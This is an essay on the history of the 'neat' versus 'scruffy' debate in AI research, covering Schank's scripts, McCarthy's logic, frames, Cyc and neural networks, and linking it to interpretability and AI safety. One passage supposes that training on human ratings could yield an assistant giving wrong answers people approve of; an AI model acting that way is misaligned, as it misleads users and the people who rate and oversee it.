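# Neats, scruffies and the expectation of understanding AI systems, from the 1970s to 2026

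## What neat and scruffy meant, and three questions the words run together

"Neat" and "scruffy" name two ways of doing research in artificial intelligence (AI). A neat looks for formal theories and wants systems whose behaviour follows from stated principles. A scruffy combines whatever techniques suit the problem and checks the result by trial. AI researchers used the words for themselves and one another in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly while arguing over whether to represent a machine's knowledge of the everyday world in formal logic or in hand-made structures such as "scripts" for familiar events. A similar argument now runs through the study of AI safety. Some researchers hold that nobody can make advanced AI safe without understanding what goes on inside it. Others expect to make it safe by experiment and correction, as engineers have done with many other technologies.

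### Where the words came from

The pair entered the research literature in 1981, when Robert Abelson, a Yale social psychologist who worked closely with AI researchers, gave a keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society. In *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, Abelson (1981) said the young discipline was already having an identity crisis. Its name joined the impulse to study thinking, human or artificial, as it really is with the impulse to be scientific, and therefore principled and exact. People who follow the first impulse build models that turn "garrulous and intractable" as they become realistic, because the world is messy. Those who follow the second sacrifice realism to describe some idealised part of the mind with an elegant formalism. Abelson caricatured their motto as "Be exactly wrong, rather than approximately right", a phrase from the statistician John Tukey.

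He then borrowed his labels from an "unnamed but easily guessable colleague" who, he reported, held that the major clashes in human affairs are between "neats" and "scruffies". Neats care most about order and predictability, while scruffies seek "the rough-and-tumble of life as it comes".

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, identifies the colleague as Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had moved from Stanford to Yale in 1974 to work with Abelson. In the newsgroup discussion *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), Drew McDermott of Yale wrote that he had "always seen Bob Abelson credited" and guessed at a date around 1980. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, had heard the 1981 talk and thought that Abelson gave the credit to Schank. Lehnert, who arrived at Yale as a student in the same summer as Schank, writes in *Cognition, Computers,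 and Car Bombs* that the two men came up with the distinction together. She adds that nobody had yet coined "scruffy" at the time of a 1975 conference, although the Yale students already sensed that their methods were left of centre. The best answer is that Schank invented the distinction between 1975 and 1981, since Abelson disclaimed the invention in print.

Abelson wrote that the same split arises in every science, and in art, politics, religion and child rearing. He took this idea from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, whose theory of personality divided people into a left-wing type, who finds value and truth within individuals, and a right-wing type, who judges behaviour by rules that hold whatever anyone feels about them. Abelson matched the scruffies to the left and the neats to the right, and said he was exaggerating "only slightly".

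Abelson's examples from the social sciences are better. Anthropologists had found they could define the kinship terms of many societies exactly by combining a few components, such as sex and generation, and they hoped to analyse the rest of culture and language in the same way. Almost nothing except kinship terms and pronouns turned out to be so orderly. Abelson likened the formal study of language to studying baseball through the physics of an idealised bat hitting an idealised ball. Someone could learn a lot about trajectories that way and never find out what a double play is. He therefore advised starting from the scruffy side and working towards the neat, so that researchers would judge what matters by the problem and not by the available method. He admitted that other people might find such work sloppy and unprincipled. The usual definitions of neat and scruffy therefore come from a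 declared scruffy.

The meanings of the words also shifted. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, a history of the labels, places them beside another opposition of the period, "logicist" against "procedural". In the *neats vs. scruffies* entry of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, neats build systems that reason roughly as people report themselves reasoning, while scruffies do not care about the resemblance so long as the program works. Abelson's usage was nearly the reverse, since his scruffies wanted psychological realism and put up with the mess to get it. According to the same Jargon File entry, the conflict "tangles together two separate issues": whether programs should reason as people do, and whether logic or looser, experience-driven methods should rule.

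### Three questions

The complaint is fair, though for an argument that runs on into AI safety a different division is more useful:

1. The question of method: should AI research proceed from formal theory or from building and testing?
2. The question of structure: does an intelligent system have a description much shorter than the system itself?
3. The question of assurance: must we understand how a system works before we can rely on it?

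Someone who is neat on all three questions answers "theory", "yes" and "yes", while someone who is scruffy on all three answers "building", "no" and "no". But people can mix the answers, and the history of stone bridges shows why.

For centuries masons sized their arches by rule of thumb, making the thickness a fixed fraction of the span for small and large arches alike (Huerta, 2006, *Galileo was Wrong*). In 1638 Galileo published an argument that seemed to condemn all such rules. Doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its strength by only four (2²), so a large structure must be stouter in proportion than a small one. Many historians of engineering accepted this argument and dismissed the masons as ignorant, even though the masons' buildings were still standing.

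Huerta answers that Galileo's law applies to problems of strength, that is, to whether the material will break. Stone resists compression so well that a masonry arch is rarely in danger of crushing, so its problem is stability. The forces pass from stone to stone along a path called the line of thrust, and the arch can stand if some such line fits inside the masonry. Whether one fits depends on the arch's shape, not its size, so a proportion that is safe for a span of ten metres is also safe for a hundred. The old rules even included a margin of safety. *Force lines in arches*, from Scotland's Oldest Bridges, gives the calculated minimum thickness of a semicircular arch as about one eighteenth of the span. The fifteenth-century architect Alberti had recommended one fifteenth without knowing anything about lines of thrust.

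A modern engineer who knows all this may side with the scruffies on method, because the masons did well to work by trial and Galileo's theory would have misled them. She sides with the neats on structure, because an arch has a short description, and had one before anybody knew it. Her answer on assurance will depend on what the bridge has to carry. Reccia, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution and structural behavior of historic masonry arch bridges* that thousands of these bridges remain in service, and that heavier traffic and ageing have raised serious concerns about their safety. Three hundred years of carrying carts is an excellent reason to trust a bridge with carts but a much weaker reason to trust it with lorries, so she will want an analysis for those.

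AI researchers have given mixed answers too. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was thoroughly scruffy about structure. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, described the mind as the work of thousands of specialised subsystems and told his colleagues to look to biology rather than physics. He also blamed the rigidity of existing programs on an excessive concern with consistency and provability, but allowed that this would "ultimately" be a proper concern, once the field had matured. In the thread from Engelson and colleagues, Sloman liked neat theories and wished for neat systems, but believed he had a neat theory of why any working intelligence must be scruffy. He argued that finding every contradiction in a large store of beliefs takes impossibly long, that errors are bound to get in, and that nobody can then work out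 exactly what to undo.

Schank's views were more consistent. In *Information Is Surprises*, Schank (1996) addressed both structure and method, writing that the mind is "a hodge-podge of a range of oddball things" and that if you build a model of it that does not work quite right, you fix it. He had little reason to worry about assurance, since the scruffy programs that Wardrip-Fruin describes rephrased newspaper reports and made up stories, and a bad story harmed nobody.

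### Neural networks, and why building one is not understanding it

Assurance matters a good deal more for the systems of today, nearly all of which are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The basic unit, a "neuron" (the likeness to a nerve cell is loose), takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, commonly replacing anything below zero with zero:

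output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is one more adjustable number. With weights of 2 and −1 and *b* at zero, inputs of 3 and 4 produce an output of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 produce zero. A single neuron does only this calculation. Networks get their power from having many neurons, arranged in layers that each feed the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights.

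No engineer picks these numbers. They start out random, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them. The procedure runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

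new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over an enormous number of examples. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to turn a predictor of text into a usable assistant.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Training alone does not ensure this, because the loss measures performance on examples and has no term for what anyone intended. Suppose every photograph of a cow in a training set also shows grass, and no other photograph does. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass will then have the same loss, but they will give different answers for a cow on a beach. Testing will reveal the fault if someone thinks to include such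 a photograph. With an assistant, the corresponding worry is that training on people's ratings produces a system that gives answers people approve of, including wrong answers whose errors they don't notice.

The makers of such a system cannot say which of the two networks they have, because they wrote only the arrangement of the neurons and the training procedure. They understand both of these, but the weights came from the data. Engineers can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but they lack an account, on a scale that a person can use, of which parts of the network respond to what and why it gave one answer and not another. Sloman had noticed by 1996 that neural networks rested on "much neat mathematics" while their actual behaviour was "pretty scruffy and hard to understand".

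Programs written by hand can also surprise their programmers. Abelson once built a program to model ideological reasoning and meant its procedures to be neutral, so that one could supply any ideology as data. Wardrip-Fruin found that the ideology of the Cold War right was already built into them. The procedures dismissed whatever a disliked source said and explained away the failings of the good side. He could discover this by reading them because, unlike in a trained network, a person had written each procedure for a purpose that was still legible.

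Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to supply them after the fact. Other methods examine only a network's inputs and outputs, measure which parts of an input influenced the result, or look for traces of a chosen concept in the network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the mechanistic approach as working from the bottom up. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, and for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The full ambition is to reverse-engineer the network completely and specify what it computes, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program for human readers.

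This would be fairly easy if every neuron stood for one thing, but often a single neuron responds to different things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Bereska and Gavves accept that a network's features need not match any human concept, and that they may drift further from human intuition as models surpass human abilities. They nevertheless call understanding the inner workings of AI "critical" for safety, which is a firm answer to the question of assurance. The programme also depends on a hopeful answer to the question of structure, although its supporters do not always say so, because a complete description as long as the network itself would be no easier to read than the weights.

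Those who put understanding first have expected it to give grounds for trusting a system in conditions nobody has yet tried, as the line of thrust does for an arch. Those who put building first have expected tests and repairs to make systems reliable enough, and theory to arrive later, if at all. Both sides have published such expectations for about half a century. In that time researchers have built the systems in question and, more recently, examined their internals, which makes it possible to compare what each side expected of understanding with what happened. Whether the later researchers inherited their positions from the neats and scruffies or reached them independently is a separate historical question.

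## The 1970s and 1980s: logic, hand-built knowledge and two ideas of explanation

Restaurant stories became a favourite test of machine common sense in the 1970s because they leave so much unstated. In one story, which *RESTKB* (Inclezan, 2019) adapts from earlier research, Nicole orders lentil soup at a vegetarian restaurant, the waitress puts the soup on the table, and Nicole enjoys it and leaves. Any adult would say that Nicole paid, although the story never mentions money. Scruffies and neats agreed that a program could give the same answer only if someone gave it knowledge about restaurants. They disagreed about the form that knowledge should take, and about whether a program with the right answers would explain anything.

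### A script for the restaurant

At Yale the knowledge took the form of a script. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, a paper of 1975, defined a script as a predetermined chain of events, each making the next possible, that describes how things normally go in a familiar situation. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and fifteen actions in four scenes, told from the customer's side:

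1. Entering: the customer walks in, looks for a table, goes over to it and sits.
2. Ordering: she gets a menu, reads it, makes up her mind and tells the waitress.
3. Eating: the food arrives and she eats it.
4. Leaving: she asks for the bill, tips the waitress, goes to the cashier, pays and walks out.

Each action is labelled with one of Schank's "primitive acts", the basic units of a notation for meaning that was supposed to work for any language. PTRANS stands for moving something (or oneself) to another place, ATRANS for transferring possession, MTRANS for passing on information and INGEST for eating or drinking. Ordering is an MTRANS, and paying is an ATRANS of money.

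The program calls up the script when the word "restaurant" appears and somebody in the story is looking for a meal. Schank did not want a sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant to trigger it. The program then matches each sentence to a place in the script. Nicole's arrival matches the first action of the first scene, her order the last action of the second scene, and her departure the last action of the script. Because the actions form a chain, the program treats everything between the matched ones as having happened too. It can report that Nicole sat down, read a menu and paid. It can also interpret "the waitress", whom the story has not introduced.

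In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) presented a program of this kind called SAM, for Script Applier Mechanism. In one of SAM's stories, John orders a hot dog, learns that there are none, asks for a hamburger instead, gets a burnt one and leaves. SAM inferred that John had probably sat down, that he did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because he was angry. Schank described a script as a set of paths that branch and rejoin at a few crucial points, rather than one fixed sequence. For a restaurant, those points are eating and paying. John did neither, and SAM could process the story only because its programmers had anticipated customers who leave angry.

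Scripts could also be used to make predictions about people. The psychologist Gordon Bower (1979) and two colleagues found that readers of stories about such routines later "remembered" actions that were part of the routine but not in the story. Abelson's camp cared about this sort of evidence because a script accounts for readers' mistakes as well as their correct answers.

Many situations have no script. Schank's example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand this without a script because they can reason from the man's goal to ways of reaching it. Schank called such general methods plans. Anyone who wants to eat something must find it, get near it and take it. If somebody else controls it, the options include asking, bargaining, threatening and stealing. Human society was too complicated to start with, so Schank worked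 out the details for a hungry bear in a wood full of talking animals. Although he was a scruffy, he hoped, rather like the neats, that a few general principles would be enough. He expected "a very small number" of goals and methods to cover the plans people use in the world.

### Axioms for the same restaurant

The alternative was older than scripts. In 1958 John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name and later led the Stanford laboratory, published *Programs with Common Sense*. It proposed programs that would manipulate everyday statements in a formal language, most likely part of the predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects and their relations. McCarthy wanted people to improve such a program by telling it new facts, without needing to know how it worked inside. He pursued this approach for the rest of his career. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) defined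 logical AI as representing an agent's world, goals and present situation by sentences in logic, with the agent deciding what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate.

RESTKB, Inclezan's library of restaurant knowledge, shows what this involves for Nicole. It contains 95 axioms, general statements that a program takes as true, about 30 classes of things and actions. Two of the axioms about movement amount to this:

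- If *A* moves to *D* at time *t*, then *A* is at *D* at time *t* + 1.
- *A* cannot move to *D* at time *t* if *A* is already at *D*.

Neither mentions restaurants, and both apply equally to Nicole, the waitress and a patient walking across a doctor's surgery. The program also needs to represent what a movement doesn't change. When Nicole walks to her table, the menu stays where it was and the door keeps its colour, and writing a separate axiom for everything each action leaves unchanged would be hopeless. McCarthy and the British logician Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. RESTKB handles it with "inertia" axioms, under which a fact persists unless something changes it.

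This approach helps when things go wrong. Suppose Nicole orders lentil soup and the waitress brings miso soup. A script with no path for a wrong dish cannot match this story. RESTKB has one axiom by which a request informs the hearer of the item requested, and another by which the hearer takes it to be a different item if some interference occurs at the same moment. A program can therefore reason back from the miso soup to the interference and suggest that the waitress or the cook misunderstood the order, without anyone having foreseen that particular mistake. Inclezan also wanted to handle a customer who leaves the table because of an urgent call and one whose bill somebody else pays. According to her, earlier systems with fixed scripts could not handle such stories in a way that scaled.

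Whether Nicole paid is harder to establish from the axioms. They describe what actions do and when they are possible, and a conclusion follows only if it holds in every case they allow. Since they allow someone to eat soup and leave without paying, they can't prove that she paid. *RESTKB* is used by a larger system that can handle this question. *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (2018) describes how that system treats the customer, waiter and cook as agents who intend certain actions in pursuit of their goals, but who may turn out not to need those actions or not to be able to perform them. The logicians therefore needed something much like Schank's script, with the usual series of actions represented as a plan in the customer's mind that events can upset.

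They gained modules that could be reused. Six of RESTKB's seven modules are not specific to restaurants, and Inclezan found that the ones for movement and communication would also serve for a visit to the doctor. A scruffy would have had to write a new script for the doctor, although a fifteen-line script is not much work. Logic alone also does not keep a large body of knowledge in order. Inclezan first wrote the library in a plainer logical language, but gave that version up because it had become difficult to manage and test.

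### The customer who ate the check

In his 1981 keynote, Abelson admitted a weakness in the script programs. A "prankish programmer" could give SAM a script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and the program would accept it. No real story would match the script, but Abelson called such a mismatch "a very weak way to recognize absurdity", and it would not occur if the story were prankish too.

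Logic does somewhat better here. RESTKB puts foods and bills in separate classes, so a single rule that only food can be eaten would exclude the prank from every story. But someone can add the sentence "bills are food", and the program will then validly derive that bills are edible, because sound inference guarantees true conclusions only from true premises. The advantage of logic is that the mistake is in one sentence, where a reader can find it and where it may contradict other sentences. In the script, the mistake consists of two actions with the wrong objects, and a program that checks only for a match accepts both.

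Abelson replied to the neats that scripts had never been as loose as they looked. Events in a script must cause or enable one another. A stereotyped sequence excludes accidents, and people repeat it because it serves standard goals. Scenes follow the layout of real places, so a script can't have a passenger step off an aeroplane into a swimming pool. The Yale group had relied on all these constraints but had mostly not written them down, though he thought a later program, POLITICS, was less exposed to pranks than SAM. It bothered him that the neats seemed to have taken over the whole idea of structural constraint. He conceded a good deal on assurance, because he wanted a reason to reject an absurd script before experience had shown it to be useless.

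### What counted as understanding

McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, of the research institute SRI International, thought that understanding common sense meant stating it as a theory, made up of declarative sentences, which record what is true, and sound rules of inference. They considered how a particular program searched for its conclusions a separate and less important matter. Nilsson (1982), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI to applied mathematics, whose techniques serve many subjects. He held that AI research should typically care more about the form of its representational languages than about what they describe, but made an exception for everyday common sense.

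Schank and Abelson had taken nearly the opposite view in their 1977 book on scripts. In passages reproduced by the Natural Language Understanding Wiki, they wrote that a drastic change of content should bring a change of form, and that they would not "force generality where it seems unnatural". For them the explanation was the working program with all its specific knowledge. This was common practice in AI. Allen Newell, a founder of the field at Carnegie Mellon, observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) that the field's successful theoretical ideas were built into computer systems, which often "speak louder than the commentary", and that outsiders and some insiders complained of finding no theory worth the name. He also dated two shifts to the 1970s, one from theorem-proving towards procedures and the other from small "atoms" of knowledge to frames.

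Minsky introduced frames in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), and Schank's scripts were a version of them. Minsky complained that theories of thinking in AI and psychology used ingredients "too minute, local, and unstructured" to account for common sense. A frame is a larger unit, a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. Its upper levels hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots, which normally come with defaults and may require a particular kind of filler, such as a person or an object of some value. The program replaces a default that doesn't fit the facts, and looks for another frame if too much of the current one doesn't fit.

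Minsky admitted that he had proposed representations without the processes to use them, and that he had written as though it were obvious how the parts were attached, when "it is not". He also defended untidiness as a policy. He argued that the brain had room for far more machinery than anyone was yet prepared to propose. Parsimony might suit later phases of a science, but he thought researchers should first find something that worked.

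He objected to logic because it represents approximations badly and because thinking always begins from imperfect plans. In ordinary logic, for example, a conclusion stays proved however many premises you add, but people assume that a bird can fly and withdraw the assumption when they learn that it is a penguin. A frame treats a default in exactly this way.

The logicians had two replies. Hayes argued in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of a frame was new notation for things logic could already express. For example, a slot for the host of a party means "every party has a host". Ordinary logic could not handle the defaults, so in 1980 McCarthy and others published new logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. If birds that are not abnormal fly, and nothing marks a particular bird as abnormal,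 we can conclude that it flies. If we then learn that the bird is a penguin, and so abnormal, we withdraw the conclusion.

McCarthy acknowledged that this was not enough for understanding stories. In a memorandum, *An example for natural language understanding and the AI problems it raises* (1976), he used a newspaper report of a robbery in which the robbers pushed a furniture salesman, Mr Hug, down a lift shaft and tried to crush him with the lift. He listed questions any reader could answer, such as why Mr Hug yelled from the bottom of the shaft and roughly how long it all took. Twenty years later he commented that the problems had not been solved "or even substantially reformulated".

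### Names, and a test for them

Drew McDermott, then at MIT and soon to move to Yale, attacked habits found in both camps. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976) he made fun of "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming part of a program after the ability it is supposed to have. A programmer might call his main loop UNDERSTAND, for example, and then assume that it understands. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, by Newell and Herbert Simon, would have caused less excitement under the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

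The restaurant script does not do very well on this test. If INGEST, ATRANS and the rest are replaced with arbitrary codes, most of what remains is a list of fifteen codes in order, with some permitted detours. A little more structure remains because Schank's primitive acts had their own rules, and INGEST required food as its object. But if SAM had applied such rules to its own scripts, Abelson's prank would have failed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became a severe critic of AI, made a related complaint, which Wardrip-Fruin quotes. He wrote that Schank had given no evidence that the scheme was more than a collection of rules of thumb that suited certain kinds of example.

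Schank could answer that the mind is also a collection of that kind, so a faithful model of it will look like one. If he was right, what Weizenbaum asked for does not exist.

### Marr's two kinds of problem

David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT, gave the clearest account of the issue in that exchange. His essay "Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View" (1977) distinguished two kinds of theory. Some problems have what Marr called a Type 1 theory, which states what has to be computed, and why, separately from any procedure for computing it. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has a short mathematical definition. Several quite different procedures compute it, and anyone who knows the definition understands what they are all for.

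Other problems may have only what Marr called a Type 2 theory. Here many processes act at once, and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His suggested example was protein folding. Many influences act on a long chain of molecules as it moves about in a fluid. Only a few influences matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to leave some influences out, so it will go wrong if most of them are crucial at some stage.

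This is the question of structure in a form that researchers could debate, but Marr saw why they would have trouble settling it. Finding a compact theory shows that one exists, but failing to find one proves very little. A large, clumsy program that works may be the best description its problem allows, or the problem may have a short theory that the programmers never looked for. He thought AI researchers should therefore look for the compact theory first. Stone arches support his view, since masons built them by rule of thumb for centuries before anyone discovered the compact theory behind them.

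Behavior in restaurants seems to depend partly on custom and partly on general regularities. Abelson insisted that customs are human inventions, shaped by social and economic pressures, and that nobody could derive them from the structure of language. Physics, likewise, does not determine whether a customer pays before or after eating. But the six general modules of RESTKB suggest that much of what happens in a restaurant does follow from regularities about moving, holding and talking that hold everywhere. Neither side could establish from a single domain how much of the rest of common sense such regularities cover.

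### The quarrel in public

The disagreement broke out in August 1981, during a panel on education at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Vancouver. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, described it in "What Is the Well-Dressed AI Educator Wearing Now?", published alongside Nilsson's essay in *AI Magazine* Vol. 3 No. 1 (1982). He had thought the argument was settled several years before. The neats, led by Nilsson, held that a complete AI education needed a strong theoretical part, with courses in subjects such as predicate logic and automata theory. The scruffies, led by Schank and Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of "expert systems" that stored specialists' knowledge, maintained that such courses were unnecessary and even harmful.

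Abelson's keynote of the same year suggests a reason for this. He warned that researchers who care most about formal tractability take small, timid steps. A student who learns logic first may therefore never get to Mr Hug.

Nilsson made the neat case in his 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that much of the knowledge programs need can and should be expressed declaratively in a logic-like language, and that other structures should have a subordinate role. Directly after the address, the association's magazine printed a rebuttal by two of his colleagues at SRI, Pentland and Fischler, titled *A More Rational View of Logic*. They signed themselves "The Loyal Opposition" and called their opponents "Logic Imperialists". They objected that defining AI by its use of logic was like defining physics by its use of partial differential equations.

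Their best argument was that formulas fix only how symbols relate to one another, not what they mean. A set of formulas written to describe freshman calculus could turn out to be identical to a set that describes the battle of Waterloo. Researchers who want a robot to find a door write a predicate called "doorp" and rarely ask what would have to happen for the robot to evaluate it. This argument applies McDermott's complaint about UNDERSTAND to the logicians. It also counts against scripts, since nothing connects the symbol INGEST to actual eating.

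Pentland and Fischler granted that logic can describe anything that can be stated exactly, but they denied that this makes it useful. Quantum mechanics can in principle describe human populations, yet nobody uses it to study them. They argued that logic suits proof, which needs consistent and sufficient premises, while perception has to work from inconsistent and insufficient evidence.

They were less convincing about two backpackers who want to divide a load fairly by body weight, while allowing for the way a lopsided split makes the bigger load disproportionately awkward. The best ratio is a solution of a sixth-degree equation for which no formula exists. Repeated approximation soon gives a good answer, but they wrote that a theorem-prover working from the axioms of algebra will get none. That claim is too strong, because the logician Alfred Tarski published a procedure in 1948 that settles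 any question of this kind about polynomials, including whether a solution lies between two given numbers. A logical system can therefore pin the ratio down as closely as anyone likes. The procedure is in general too slow to be practical, so they were right about how useful the logical approach is but wrong about whether it can produce an answer.

Defenders of logic could also let a program hand the arithmetic to an ordinary numerical routine. Pentland and Fischler replied that logic contributes no reasoning if the routine does all of it. A stronger defence was to treat logic as a specification language, in which axioms can correctly describe what a system knows or ought to do, whatever goes on inside it. Nilsson's programme survives on that view, but no longer as a guide to building the machine.

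Nilsson himself later moved partly away from logical proof. In the 1990s he designed "teleo-reactive" programs to control robots. These programs continually check an ordered list of conditions against what the robot senses, and carry out the action attached to the first condition that holds. The conditions can still be logical statements, but the robot does not prove a theorem before it moves.

### McDermott's break with logic

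McDermott retreated further. He had helped invent the 1980 logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but he and Steve Hanks, a student at Yale, found that they gave the wrong answer about a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man who was alive at the start. The axioms state that firing a loaded gun kills the target and that facts normally persist. People conclude that the man dies.

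The logics did not single out the expected outcome. They selected the course of events with the fewest exceptions to the assumption that facts persist, and two courses tied. In the expected one, the gun stays loaded and the man dies. In the other, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason, and the man survives. Each course contains one exception, and nothing in the axioms favours the first. A simple program that worked through the events in order, carrying each fact forward until something changed it, would get the right answer without these logics.

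In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott gave up the programme he called logicism. Its supporters hoped to express everyday knowledge in logic first and work out later how a program would use it. This makes sense only if a significant part of thinking is deduction, and McDermott now believed that it is not. Most interesting inferences, such as forming a plan or explaining a surprise, reach conclusions that the premises do not guarantee, and he did not think attempts to extend deduction to cover them had worked. He concluded that researchers would have to write programs to find out what knowledge was needed.

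He gave up on the gun problem too soon. Logicians repaired the logic within a few years, and the inertia axioms in RESTKB belong to a later family of logics that handles the story correctly. His broader criticism has held up better. The repairs came after everyone knew which answer the logic was supposed to give, so an outsider could reasonably ask how far to trust it on a story whose ending nobody knew.

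### Cyc

Douglas Lenat had already begun the largest attempt to write down common sense. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies in Texas. He thought programs were brittle because they lacked the millions of ordinary facts that people never bother to state, and he saw no shortcut to supplying them. He planned to have his staff enter facts by hand until Cyc could understand enough English to acquire the rest by reading.

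Cyc fits neither label. Lenat expected no compact theory of common sense, which made him a scruffy on the question of structure, and the first version stored its knowledge in frames. But within a few years the team had moved to a language based on predicate calculus, because they needed to state things that did not fit into a frame's slots. They kept a collection of special-purpose procedures behind it to make inference fast enough. They also gave up on keeping the whole store consistent and divided it into "microtheories", each of which only had to be internally consistent. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in one microtheory while vampires do not exist in another.

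Lenat expected the change from hand-coding to reading to come in the mid-1990s. People were still writing Cyc's axioms long after that.

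## 1986 to 2011: statistical methods win, and trained networks prove hard to read

*A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) counted how AI researchers divided in practice. It classified 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI-90, the main American AI conference of 1990. A single reader read all 160 and left out ten that he did not understand or could not fit into the scheme. He recorded each paper's aim and the evidence it gave of success.

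The papers fell into two groups with little overlap. Cohen called 104 of them model-centred, because they defined formal models of a behaviour or task, proved theorems about the models, or presented algorithms. Another 37 were system-centred and described programs with many parts, built for jobs too big for one algorithm. Eight papers did both and one did neither. Cohen associated the two groups with the old neat and scruffy styles, and they differed in most of what he measured:

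| | Model-centred (104) | System-centred (37) | Both (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract examples, or no example | 76% | 11% | 3 papers |
| Some analysis of the work | 79% | 43% | 6 papers |
| Hypotheses or other expectations | 22% | 11% | 5 papers |

To count as having an expectation, a paper had to do more than claim that its program would work. It might make a prediction, follow up an earlier result, or report a surprise or a failure. Only four of the 150 papers reported a failure.

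Another of Cohen's figures is awkward for the scruffies, whose case rested on trying things out. Among papers that described repeated trials, 91% of the model-centred ones reported performance results, compared with 36% of the system-centred ones. Cohen had expected the opposite, which is some evidence that his prejudices did not produce the result. But nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the papers the same way, and Cohen admitted that the distinction between an informal analysis and no analysis was very subjective. Some of the numbers are also small, as the 11% of system-centred papers with expectations is only four papers.

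### Why neither method was enough

Cohen concluded that neither method could support the design of intelligent systems by itself. The modellers often proved how an algorithm would perform in the worst case, which reveals little about how it usually performs. They also worked on very small problems. Hanks and McDermott's story of the loaded gun had become a standard exercise, and Cohen quoted a warning from Ronald Brachman, a specialist in knowledge representation, that such problems might not be fair. They describe a world in a handful of axioms and so leave out facts that a sensible reasoner would want.

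Builders usually claimed that their system produced a certain behaviour. Cohen objected that this tests nothing, since nobody had said such a program was impossible. A demonstration also does not show why the program works, when it will fail or whether another design would do better. Lenat and Feigenbaum had defended building programs by arguing that most of the surprises were still to come, and that researchers would find them by running programs. Cohen replied that people can be surprised only if they expected something, and that expectations come from a model, even a rough one.

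Cohen proposed that researchers build models and systems together. He said we understand a system when we can predict, with some success, how a change in its design or surroundings will change its behaviour. Matt Ginsberg, a logician, replied that Cohen had misjudged the state of the field. He compared AI to medieval chemistry and said nobody would turn lead into gold before someone invented nuclear physics. Cohen answered that AI had two goals, formal models of intelligence and working systems, and that each needed the other.

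One of his best examples of the combination concerned a neural network that was remarkably good at scheduling. Steven Minton and three colleagues ran experiments to find out why, and arrived at a simple rule: take an item that conflicts with others and move it to wherever it causes the fewest conflicts. They then derived a limit on how often the rule goes wrong:

chance of a mistake ≤ (*k* − 1) × exp(−2(*pc* − *d*)² / *c*)

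Here *k* is the number of places an item could go, *c* is the number of constraints on it, *p* is the chance that a wrong place violates any one constraint, and *d* is the number of other items still in the wrong place. The limit applies while *pc* is larger than *d*. With ten places, 100 constraints, *p* of one half and 30 other items misplaced, the chance of a mistake is at most about 0.003. With 40 misplaced, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A designer can conclude that the rule is good for repairing a schedule that is already mostly right. Minton's group put it into a program for scheduling space shuttle payloads.

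This network was easier to understand partly because engineers had set its connections by hand, based on the constraints of the problem. The networks that attracted the most attention after 1986 learned their connections through training.

### Neat mathematics, scruffy networks

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error, could train networks with "hidden" layers between input and output. The hidden neurons came to respond to useful features that nobody had specified. Researchers called the revived field connectionism.

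Sloman thought that connectionism gave the neat and scruffy contrast a "strange twist". In the thread from Engelson and colleagues, he recalled that for most of the 1970s one could tell the two styles apart by laboratory. Stanford favoured logic and general-purpose methods, while MIT held that such methods could not work without a lot of domain-specific knowledge. Connectionists fitted neither style, because their mathematics was neat but their networks' behaviour was scruffy.

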